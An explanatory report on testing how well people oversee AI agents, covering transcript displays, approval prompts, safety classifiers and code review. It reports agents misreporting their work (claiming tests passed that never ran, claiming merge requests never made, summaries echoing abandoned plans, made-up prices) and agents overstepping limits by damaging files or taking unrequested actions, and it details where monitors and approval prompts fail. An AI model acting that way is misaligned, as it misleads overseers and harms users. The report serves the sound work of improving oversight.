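### Asking what could still go wrong

The statement about the insider who sells people's data is a good model for comprehension questions, because participants can't answer it by repeating a sentence from the explanation. To write more questions like it, a team can list events the guarantee rules out and harmful events it doesn't, then describe each as something that might happen to the user.

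Here is an example for a customer of the audited AI service:

*The service's attestation is valid and shows that its model scored 97% in a safety audit. Assume that the hardware works correctly. Which of these could still be true?*

- *(a) The provider replaced the audited model with an unrelated one last week.*
- *(b) The audit contained no questions about legal documents.*
- *(c) The summary you have just received leaves out an important clause.*
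- *(d) The model scored 79%, and someone changed the figure in the public record.*

The correct choices are (b) and (c). The second example is for a manager who has to approve the payment agent's specification:

*Software has proved that the agent never releases a payment over $10,000 unless a manager has already approved it. Assume that the proof is correct. Which of these could still happen?*

- *(a) The agent pays an $18,000 invoice in two parts of $9,000.*
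- *(b) The agent releases $12,000 and a manager approves it an hour later.*
- *(c) The agent sends $9,000 to a fraudster.*
- *(d) The agent releases $40,000 that no manager ever approves.*

Here the correct choices are (a) and (c). In both examples, someone who thinks the proof guarantees everything will select nothing, and someone who trusts no proof will select all four. Each will be right about two of the four statements, so a single accuracy score would not distinguish them. The team should report two figures, like a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, for the share of real dangers that people recognize and the share of impossible events that they wrongly fear.

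One question for each limit isn't enough, because the wording can greatly affect the result. McCall and colleagues used a statement in each scenario to test whether people knew that protecting data doesn't guarantee a good product. They found that 82% rightly rejected the statement that a medical AI's diagnoses would always be correct, but only 51% rejected the statement that new light bulbs would have features relevant to the buyer. The first statement is easy to reject without knowing anything about trusted execution environments, since few people believe that diagnoses are always correct.

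The questions also need to state their assumptions. In the second survey, agreeing that "We cannot be sure that a TEE is configured correctly" counted as a wrong answer, but a specialist who worries about flaws in the chip might reasonably agree. Adding "assume that the hardware works correctly" would remove the problem, and the team can ask about faulty hardware separately.

Participants in that survey could reread the explanation while they answered. This is realistic for a customer who reads the explanation and decides on the same web page, but not for an executive who heard a presentation last month. It also helps to ask people to describe the guarantee in their own words before they see any options, because a list of dangers may suggest some they would never have thought of. The last question should be about the decision itself, such as whether they would send the firm's contracts and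 what else they would want to know first.

### Letting software and specialists do the checking

McCall and colleagues conclude that decisions about trusted execution environments are best left to experts. That is sensible for most users, who have no use for a hash and can't judge the software it represents, but it means they have to trust whoever does the checking.

A dishonest AI provider that supplies the app for checking the attestation could make it display a green tick without checking anything, much as the researchers did with the smart speakers. The firm could use an independent checker instead, but it has to trust its author to keep the list of approved versions up to date and remove versions with known flaws.

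Specialists who review the software need some independence too. In the transparency study, 60% of the usable written answers were about objectivity. Many people distrusted reviews by the developer's own staff, and some thought the developer might pressure outside experts as well. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* proposes that reviewers sign their reviews, so anyone can see who vouched for which version. Signing makes it possible to hold careless reviewers to account, but the paper leaves methods for catching and penalizing them to later work.

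A signed review also helps only if the reviewed code is the code that runs. Amazon published an audit of the design behind its protected environments, but the audit gave no technical guarantee that the design matched the systems in use. Reproducible builds can close this gap for software because anyone can compile the public source code and check that the result has the same hash as the approved version.

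It is harder to avoid trusting the hardware maker. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, everyone had to trust Amazon, which supplied both the protected environment and the cloud. They suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that customers can choose which attestation to believe. But each additional environment holds another copy of the model and the test questions, and a flaw in any one environment could leak both.

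Even so, delegation puts the technical questions to people who might be able to answer them, though those people still need testing. The law firm could give its security engineer a set of attestations with planted faults, such as an approved version with a known vulnerability, an environment running in debugging mode, or an audit score for a different model. It could also include a seemingly independent review by the provider's own staff.

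Ordinary users need a different test because they will mainly see the tool when a check fails, as with key comparison in messengers. The smart speaker app couldn't distinguish a compromised speaker from a transmission error, so it told people to try again and to reset the speaker if the check kept failing. This advice is reasonable, but if nearly all failures are transmission errors, people will learn to repeat the check until it passes. A test of such an app should include a failure that persists after the reset, and record whether people stop using the speaker.

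## Testing whether reviewers find errors in an AI agent's record

An attestation can prove which agent ran, but someone has to read the transcript to find out whether the agent did its job properly. For the aquarium question, that meant reading the agent's plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. A coding agent's transcript is mostly the files it read, the edits it made, and the commands it ran with their output.

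A reviewer needs only a small part of an agent's record. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 transcripts of web tasks and marked every step that someone would need in order to trace or check the answer. They marked 297 of the 1,177 steps, or about 25%. In the others, the agent was mostly loading home pages, scrolling, retrying failed actions, or following searches it later abandoned. The marking took about 20 hours, or twelve minutes per transcript, and few people who delegate a task to save time will do that themselves.

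Designers therefore shorten the transcript, which risks cutting the step that contains the fault. Some faults don't appear even in a complete transcript, because it lists what the agent did, not what it left out. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants also asked the agent for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. Five of the ten completed attempts went wrong, mostly because the agent never scrolled to a section whose heading was already visible.

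### Three shorter displays

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of condensing a transcript. The first was a flowchart with a box for each important action and arrows showing the order. The second, a citation display, was a short account of the answer and how the agent reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third was an early version of the checklist of requirements and assumptions used in their final study. The researchers made all the displays by hand, and participants could always open the original transcript.

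Twelve people each judged three finished answers per display, two of them wrong. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers recognized | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7 min 7 s |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9 min 2 s |

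Each display scored only three judgements higher than the one above it, and the questions differed between displays. The marking also favored the citations, because "insufficient information" counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

Participants may have caught more errors with the list because it made them read more, which would also explain the extra time. They found it hard to connect the list's separate items to what the agent had done, and they went back to the original transcript eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

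### The aquarium question on each display

When the agent answered a question about the Seattle Aquarium, it often estimated the youth price and consistently assumed that the family lived outside Washington. The assumption about residence was harder to notice. It came from the layout of the aquarium's website, which requires visitors to tick a box to claim the price for Washington residents. When the agent answered the same question about the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington.

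A reviewer would have to look for these two faults in different places:

| Display | The estimated youth price | The family's address |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | One line among many, where the agent gives up looking and chooses a figure | No line at all, though a screenshot may include the unticked box |
| Flowchart | Probably hidden in a box such as "Calculate savings" | Nothing, because leaving a box unticked isn't an action |
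| Citations | A price with no source to open | A link to genuine prices for non-residents, which looks like good evidence |
| Requirements and assumptions | A requirement to find the price, left unticked | An entry such as "The family lives outside Washington" |
| Live copy of the ticket page | No page to open for this price | An unticked box, which the reviewer can tick to see the price change |

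The list of assumptions works best here, but only if whoever writes it thinks to include the address. In the study, a researcher wrote the list and had time to study each transcript. A finished product would need software to detect assumptions that the agent never mentioned, and if the software missed them, the list would be reassuringly short. Two participants in the third study suspected that assumptions had been missed when they saw few or none listed.

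Testers can also remove this kind of fault by accident. Zhang and colleagues used the museum question in their own study but added that the family lived in Washington. This gave the question a single right answer, which made it easier to mark, but reviewers no longer had a hidden assumption to find.

### Why a reasonable process misleads reviewers

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Six of the twelve gave this reason at least once. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same themselves.

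The process often was reasonable. A sensible person would answer the aquarium question by finding the price of the passes and the tickets, multiplying the ticket prices by four, and subtracting. An agent that makes up the youth price follows the same plan, so a reviewer who compares the plan with his or her own will find nothing wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the process looks sensible behind 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. A reviewer who began by giving the answer an even chance of being right should then raise that chance only slightly:

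$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.85}\approx0.53$$

Looking at the process helps when the agent has skipped a step. One participant rejected a list of family hikes because the agent had never checked whether the people who recommended them in reviews had children. Looking at the process helps much less when the agent took the right step but got the wrong result.

Evidence can mislead people in the same way just by being present. Four participants accepted a wrong answer partly because the display contained supporting material, and several didn't open all the screenshots behind a single claim. In the third study, nine of the twelve participants checked parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and participants often missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium example, the answer could be wrong even if the subtraction was correct.

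Chatbot users seem to reason similarly. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident than those who used web search, even when their accuracy was low. Several said the answers "sounded reasonable".

A larger study of programmers suggests that people look harder when code visibly fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python tasks and a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a defect that caused a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some produced it but misread it. An observer counting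 their clicks, keystrokes and code runs could have wrongly concluded that they were supervising the agent well.

### What twelve people can show

In their third study, which compared the finished checklist with the original display, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported the differences as Hedges' $g$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual results:

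$$g=\left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\times\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the two averages, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of results in each, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. The part in brackets corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate an effect. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Participants caught 13 wrong answers with each display, taking an average of 230 seconds per catch with the new display and 271 with the old one. The spread was about 62 seconds, so the difference is about −0.67 times the spread. The correction brings this to a $g$ of −0.65. If times follow a bell curve, the average catch with the new display was faster than about 74% of catches with the old one.

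| Measure | Hedges' $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to catch an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are very wide, so the new display may save a lot of time or add a little, and it could make people moderately less accurate or much more accurate.

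The time saving also covers only the judgements in which people caught an error. The 13 errors caught with one display may not have been the same 13 caught with the other, and some may have been quicker to find. Across all judgements, the new display saved only 12 seconds.

The interval for confidence is the only one of the study's nine that excludes zero. If the display had no effect and the nine results were independent, at least one interval would still exclude zero 37% of the time. The interval for confidence is also approximate, because its formula treats the 22 judgements as coming from different people. Taken alone, the rise in confidence is a reason to run a larger study.

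### Confidence when the reviewer is wrong

An increase in confidence isn't bad in itself, since people should feel surer when a display helps them. The trouble comes when confidence no longer distinguishes right judgements from wrong ones. The third study's averages, on its seven-point scale, suggest that this happened:

| Judgement | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 (22 judgements) | 4.71 (24) |
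| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 (11) | 4.82 (11) |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 (13) | 4.23 (13) |
| Rejected a right answer | 1.50 (2) | None |

With the old display, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a right one, so a company could have sent every hesitant acceptance to a second reviewer. With the new display, the gap disappeared, and people who accepted a wrong answer were slightly more confident than those who accepted a right one. A second reviewer who saw only the hesitant cases would have missed many of the wrong answers.

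The numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they show what a tester should calculate. Average confidence across the whole study rose from 4.17 to 4.60, which could be mistaken for good news.

### Checking the pages themselves

HANSEL, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, replaces the record with the web pages the agent relied on. A language model selects those pages from the transcript, and HANSEL reopens them as working pages with the agent's searches and filters in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one example, an agent was asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched Highland Park instead. A reviewer could see the wrong place name in the search box, correct it and get new results without starting again.

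Fourteen people recruited through a university checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four and a standard chat display with source links for the other four, and could read the step-by-step transcript with both.

| | Standard display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Correct final answer when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
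| Average time, when the final answer was correct | 168 s | 130 s |
| Average confidence out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The improvements in time and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Participants had to supply the right answer themselves, and someone who recognized a wrong answer but couldn't correct it counted as a failure, so the 61% and 68% aren't hit rates in the usual sense.

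The recordings show how participants spent their time. In 10 of the 42 successful checks with the standard display, participants began by opening a browser and redoing the task themselves. Nobody did this in the 46 successful checks with HANSEL, and in half of those, participants never left HANSEL.

That saves effort, but reviewers then depend on which pages HANSEL selects. The researchers themselves marked 211 pages in the transcripts as evidence, and HANSEL found about 182 of them. HANSEL also discards failed searches and abandoned plans, which are sometimes the best clue. In the aquarium example, a reviewer who saw the failed search for a youth price would have known that the agent had made one up. With HANSEL, the reviewer would have to notice that no page supported the price.

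Some participants used the highlighted pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepted its answer, which is the same mistake people made with the flowchart. Some of the average rise in confidence of more than a point may therefore be unwarranted, but the average doesn't separate right judgements from wrong ones.

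*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simpler task. People checked AI-generated answers faster when they saw either the relevant passages or a language model's explanation, and neither aid reduced their accuracy. The two aids affected reliance and trust differently. One interpretation is that people accepted more answers when a model explained them.

Faster checking is valuable even if people catch no more errors. HANSEL cut the time per successful check by about 22%, so checking would remain worthwhile at a fault rate about 22% lower, by the comparison of effort and benefit used for security warnings. We don't know whether people would check more often, because the researchers asked everyone to check every answer and watched them do it. The agents that produced the transcripts also got only about 40% of the benchmark tasks right. Better agents make fewer mistakes,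 and their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

### What agents leave out of their own summaries

Many people read only the message that an agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares these messages with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. The software around the agent, rather than the agent itself, records these logs.

A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message made four claims. On average, the messages mentioned about one action in eleven. Omitting actions isn't necessarily a fault, since most steps don't matter to a reviewer and a complete message would be as long as the log. The more worrying result is that the share of actions left out was almost unrelated to whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, the messages left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

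Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average. When they kept to the plan, their messages tended to match the log, but the further they departed from the plan, the more their messages resembled the original plan (a correlation of 0.55). This comparison uses only the order of broad types of action, such as reading, editing and running commands. Both measures in the correlation also depend on the same log, so some of the correlation may be an artifact of the calculation.

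Some claims were plainly unsupported. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. Another claimed to have created a request to merge its code, but the log contained no such action. The researchers hand-checked 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle and found no supporting action for 63 of them (64%). Because the sample was limited to those harder cases, 64% is not the error rate for agents' messages in general.

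False reports about tests are especially harmful because developers rely heavily on tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which also reported the spot-checking described earlier, found that some of its seventeen developers treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the seventeen worked at the researchers' own company. Code can pass its tests and still contain defects, as the silent defects in the Python study showed. A developer who trusts an agent's report that the tests passed may be relying on tests that never ran.

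A display could link each claim about a result to the action that verified it, and mark the claims that have no such action. If a language model made those links, it would need its own test. When the researchers had a model judge the same 99 claims, its verdicts matched the human's on only 55. It accepted 37 claims the human had rejected and rejected 7 the human had accepted, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. The study involved no readers, so it can't show how often these messages lead people to a wrong decision.

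### What to record besides accuracy

Some tests of transcript displays measure how fast people can look things up. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) reports a trial in which five people searched for transcripts with particular features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. For *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two transcripts, including what the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. These tests are useful for someone debugging an agent, or for an auditor with software that searches transcripts, because both know what they are looking for. A reviewer who doesn't know whether there is a fault has a harder job, and only a test with planted faults will measure how well they do it.

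In such a test, the team should report time separately for faults caught and faults missed, because a display that leads people to accept bad answers quickly will lower the average time. The team should also ask reviewers how confident they are after every judgement and compare their confidence in wrong acceptances with their confidence in right ones, as in the table above.

The team should also record which evidence each reviewer opened. It can decide in advance which item would reveal each planted fault. In the invented payments company, this might be the forged email that gave a supplier's new bank details. Suppose 20 clerks release that payment, 14 without opening the email and 6 after opening it. The company could put the email next to the bank details for the 14, but the 6 need help recognizing a forgery.

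Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked where participants looked, but eye tracking can't show whether someone understood what they saw. Asking reviewers for their reasons helps to check this too, and it can reveal people who noticed a fault and accepted it. One participant in the first agent study received five of the six tuna recipes, saw that one was missing, and judged the list "probably good enough". If the test counts that as a missed error, the team may redesign a display that worked.

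## Testing approval prompts over many repetitions

Unlike a transcript review, which covers a finished task, an approval prompt stops the agent partway through so the user can approve or reject a single step. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day, so a test that shows each participant only ten can't show how people respond to later ones.

Attention to a repeated message falls quickly. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which activity in the visual processing center dropped the second time participants saw a security warning and kept dropping with each repetition. Attention recovers after a break, and changing a warning's appearance slows the decline. This inattention can also spread from one program to another, so people may have already learned to dismiss similar messages before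 they see a new approval prompt.

Some of the decline is reasonable. If 6% of prompts were dangerous, a run of 50 harmless ones would happen less than 5% of the time ($0.94^{50}\approx0.045$). A developer who has approved 50 harmless commands can therefore conclude that dangerous ones are rare. Habit and experience both lead to quick approval, and only a test with a dangerous prompt late in the session can show whether developers would approve that one too.

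### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran such a test for its August 2026 announcement. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Each saw one dangerous command partway through a session. The command existed only as text in a prompt, so approving it did no harm.

The 95% confidence interval for the testers' hit rate of 13.6% runs from 11.6% to 15.8%. The published counts are also enough to work out how often the testers agreed with Anthropic's classifier, a language model that screens each action before it runs and that blocked 89% of the same commands:

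| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the commands that got past the classifier also looked less alarming to people. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison, an independent developer, points out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

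Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier. If the dangerous commands resembled the ones it had designed the classifier to block, the comparison would favor the classifier. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and a developer protecting a real project would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew about the evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual. These effects would have to be very large to eliminate the difference, because developers would need to catch about six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

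Other figures make the missing false-alarm rate less of a problem. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use, so if nearly all prompts are harmless, their false-alarm rate can't be much above 3%. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by employees. These figures come from other people and an earlier version of the classifier, but they make it unlikely that the classifier scored 89% by blocking nearly everything.

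The experiment is therefore good evidence that people who routinely click through approval prompts stop few obvious dangers. It provides little evidence about an engineer who is deliberately checking a change to a live system, and Anthropic still recommends that people review such changes themselves.

### Making the test long enough

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' overall rate of 13.6% therefore depends on when the commands appeared, and it would have been about 17% if every tester had seen one early.

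The announcement doesn't say how many testers reached 50 prompts. If only 20 did, one refusal would give the reported 5%, but the confidence interval would run from about 1% to 24% and include the early rate. With 200 testers, it would run from about 3% to 9%. The announcement also doesn't say whether the vendor randomized each command's position. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, in which case their low hit rate wouldn't show that anyone had changed.

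A team can avoid this problem by choosing at random, before each session, where the dangerous command will appear. By the sample-size formula used for the payment screens, the test would need 106 people at each position, each seeing one dangerous command, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%. Some people assigned to the late position will stop before they reach it, and the team should report how many.

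Even a long session lasts only a day. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a design for longer trials. They write about decision aids, such as software that recommends a diagnosis, but the reasoning also fits prompts. Of the 274 randomized trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes over repeated use. They divide a tool's total effect at a given time, $\tau$, into two parts:

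$$\tau=\delta+\Delta$$

The immediate effect, $\delta$, is the tool's effect on someone using it for the first time at that moment. The habituation effect, $\Delta$, is the outcome for someone who has used the tool all along minus the outcome for that newcomer. Suppose newcomers stop 17% of dangerous commands, experienced users stop 5%, and nobody stops any without a prompt. The immediate effect is then 17 percentage points, the habituation effect is −12, and the total is 5. A short test would measure an effect of 17 points, even though the effect soon falls to 5.

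Wang and Baiocchi stagger the start to measure the two parts separately. In a company, one random group of developers might start getting the prompts on Monday and another a week later. When the second group starts, both groups see the same dangerous command. Both are using the same version of the agent in the same busy week, so the difference between them comes from the extra week of prompts. Turning the prompts off for some developers partway through shows whether those developers have become worse at checking commands without prompts.

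A trial over several days can also show how much attention recovers overnight. Testing people for a single long afternoon may exaggerate the decline. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings about chatbot risks, likewise calls for longer field trials to find out whether people still pay attention once the novelty wears off.

### Approvals and bypasses in ordinary use

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. This is some evidence that they haven't stopped reading altogether. However, people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring another approach, and a plan probably gives them more to object to than a single command does. We can't tell from these rates whether people notice danger better in a plan without planting faults in both plans and permission prompts.

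The 97% also leaves out every prompt that users have switched off. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules were very broad. Many users, for example, had approved anything run through the Python interpreter, which in practice allows almost any command. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

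The overall catch rate should include sessions in which people have turned prompts off. If prompts appear in 75% of sessions and people catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands they see, prompts stop about 10% of dangerous commands overall, assuming these commands are equally common in all sessions. A more demanding prompt could help people catch more of the commands they see but still reduce overall protection if it annoyed enough people into turning it off.

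In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of 107 practitioners said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after many similar requests. About a fifth (20.6%) approved requests by default, and 47.7% believed they read them carefully. More than three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These self-reports are worth checking by observation, because the testers caught few of the clearly dangerous commands.

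People who are careful with one kind of check may not be careful with another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code review won't make up for this, because a command can delete files or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts, but the result gives little support to the idea that telling people about incidents will keep them attentive.

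The survey itself ran into careless clicking. Wu and colleagues discarded 251 responses because people had completed them too quickly.

### Code reviewers who approve more over time

Repetition may also affect code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on GitHub. The reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of each reviewer's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

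This looks like declining attention, but it could also mean that agents wrote better code. If reviewers approve all sound code, the approval rate depends on the base rate of faults $b$ and the hit rate $h$:

$$\text{approval rate}=1-b\times h$$

The product $b\times h$ fell from 0.699 to 0.632. If 75% of the pull requests were faulty throughout, the reviewers' hit rate fell from about 93% to 84%. If the reviewers caught every fault throughout, the share of faulty pull requests fell from about 70% to 63%. These two cases can't be told apart from approval rates alone.

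Yu and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence for habituation:

| Evidence | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of human-written code fell, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June | Reviewers became more lenient about all code | Agents' code improved |
| The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat | Later changes were smaller and so easier to approve | Changes of the same size were better |
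| Approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the date | Agents simply improved over the year | Reviewers learned to give agents better instructions |
| Comments fell most among reviewers whose approvals rose | Reviewers approved more but commented just as much | Better code gave them less to comment on |

The comparison of experience with date is the best evidence against the explanation that the code improved, but it is fragile. Half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, and each person's experience grew as the months passed, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than Yu and colleagues suggest. They argue that people who had merely come to trust the agents would have inspected the code just as closely, but comments mostly record the problems people found, not how closely they looked.

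Workload is another possibility. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That includes time in the queue, so reviewers with a growing backlog may have spent less time on each change even if their attention hadn't faded.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality. A team could get one by giving new reviewers a random sample of early and late approvals, without saying which is which. If the late approvals contain more faults, the original reviewers probably became less careful. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers. This could restore attention, but it would do little about a backlog and would waste time if the code had simply improved.

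### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Failed user review was a contributing factor in 105 reports. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't give them enough information to judge the action. A few reports involved both problems.

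Reports like these can't provide a hit rate, because someone who refuses a bad command has little reason to report it. They also can't show that poorly worded prompts are a smaller problem than switched-off ones, since poor wording may be one reason people switch prompts off.

In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt displayed a long script with error checks and offered to stop asking about the script's editing command. Accepting would have let the agent use that command on any file without asking again. The prompt could have described the script's effect in one line, giving the file's name and the old and new words.

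### Rules that users write in advance

If people tire of deciding about each action, they could decide beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in one day, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

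One group approved or refused each action. For another, a language model allowed eight safe actions and left the group to decide on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The last group wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Wrote their own rules |
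|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on prompts and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve each action (confidence interval 8 to 32). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules rarely determined whether an action was allowed. For private information, "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach without interfering with the task, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". When the prompts then appeared, they approved two thirds of the overreach.

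The study can't show why they approved so much. Perhaps having rules in place made them feel protected. The most cautious people may also have chosen "never" and so seen fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate on the remaining prompts. That can't explain the lower overall protection, though, because the 39.6% includes everything that "never" blocked. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

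The test was probably too short to show the main benefit of fewer prompts. Cutting the number from 18 to 10 didn't increase the share of overreach that people blocked, but few people would be worn out after 18 prompts. The participants also had nothing to do except decide about the assistant's actions, and more than a third of those actions were overreach. Both conditions would help explain why the group that approved every action did so much better than Anthropic's testers, who were busy coding and faced one bad command.

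Participants may also have welcomed some of the overreach. In the same group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The study counts this as a missed fault because nobody had asked for the call. Excluding that action raises the group's hit rate from 60% to 68%. A team that plants this kind of fault should first ask some users whether they would object to it.

### Comparing the remedies

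The main remedies are to show fewer prompts, describe effects in the prompts, ask people to approve whole plans, and let software screen the actions. Each can fail in its own way, so each needs its own planted fault:

| Remedy | How it can fail | What to plant |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | A broad rule lets a dangerous action run unseen | A dangerous action that users' existing rules allow |
| Prompts that state effects | People stop reading the new wording as well | The same action with the old and new wording, early and late in a session |
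| Review of whole plans | The agent departs from the plan after approval | One dangerous step in the plan and another that the agent adds later |
| Automated screening | The software misses the danger, or asks a person who approves it | One action that the software misses and another that it passes to the user |

*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts say whether and how users can undo an action, and reserve stronger warnings for actions they can't undo. Better wording is worth having, but it only helps people who read it. In the study of user-written rules, the prompts were in plain language and included details such as the recipient and the amount of money, yet people who saw every action still approved 40% of the overreach.

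It's also hard to predict what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues address this by letting the agent work on a provisional copy of the files, so the user can see the actual changes at the end and decide whether to keep them. The system still asks before any access that can't be undone, such as reading a password. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 prompts per task with this system and 0.9 without it. A script answered those prompts, so the result shows fewer interruptions but not better decisions. In another test, 11 tasks had hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and reversed them in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job, leaving the user to catch it in the final review. These experiments don't show that users would catch it, and users could get used to approving the final changes as well.

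Plans are easier to review because there are fewer of them, but approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The coding agents in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* dropped some of their planned steps. Checks between steps could catch these departures. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment in which 48 people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. A team would still have to measure whether people catch more faults that way without tiring of the extra checks.

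Automated screening has the strongest evidence so far, but its benefit depends on what happens after the software flags an action. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. At the rates Anthropic reports, the classifier would block about nine dangerous actions and four harmless ones. If it instead asked a user who refused dangerous actions as rarely as the testers did, the user would stop only about one of the nine. Even if people pay more attention when most prompts are serious, they may still approve many actions they should refuse. In the study of user-written rules, seven of the ten actions that the model passed to users were overreach, and users approved 46% of them. It is safer for the software to block a flagged action by default and make the user take a deliberate step to allow it.

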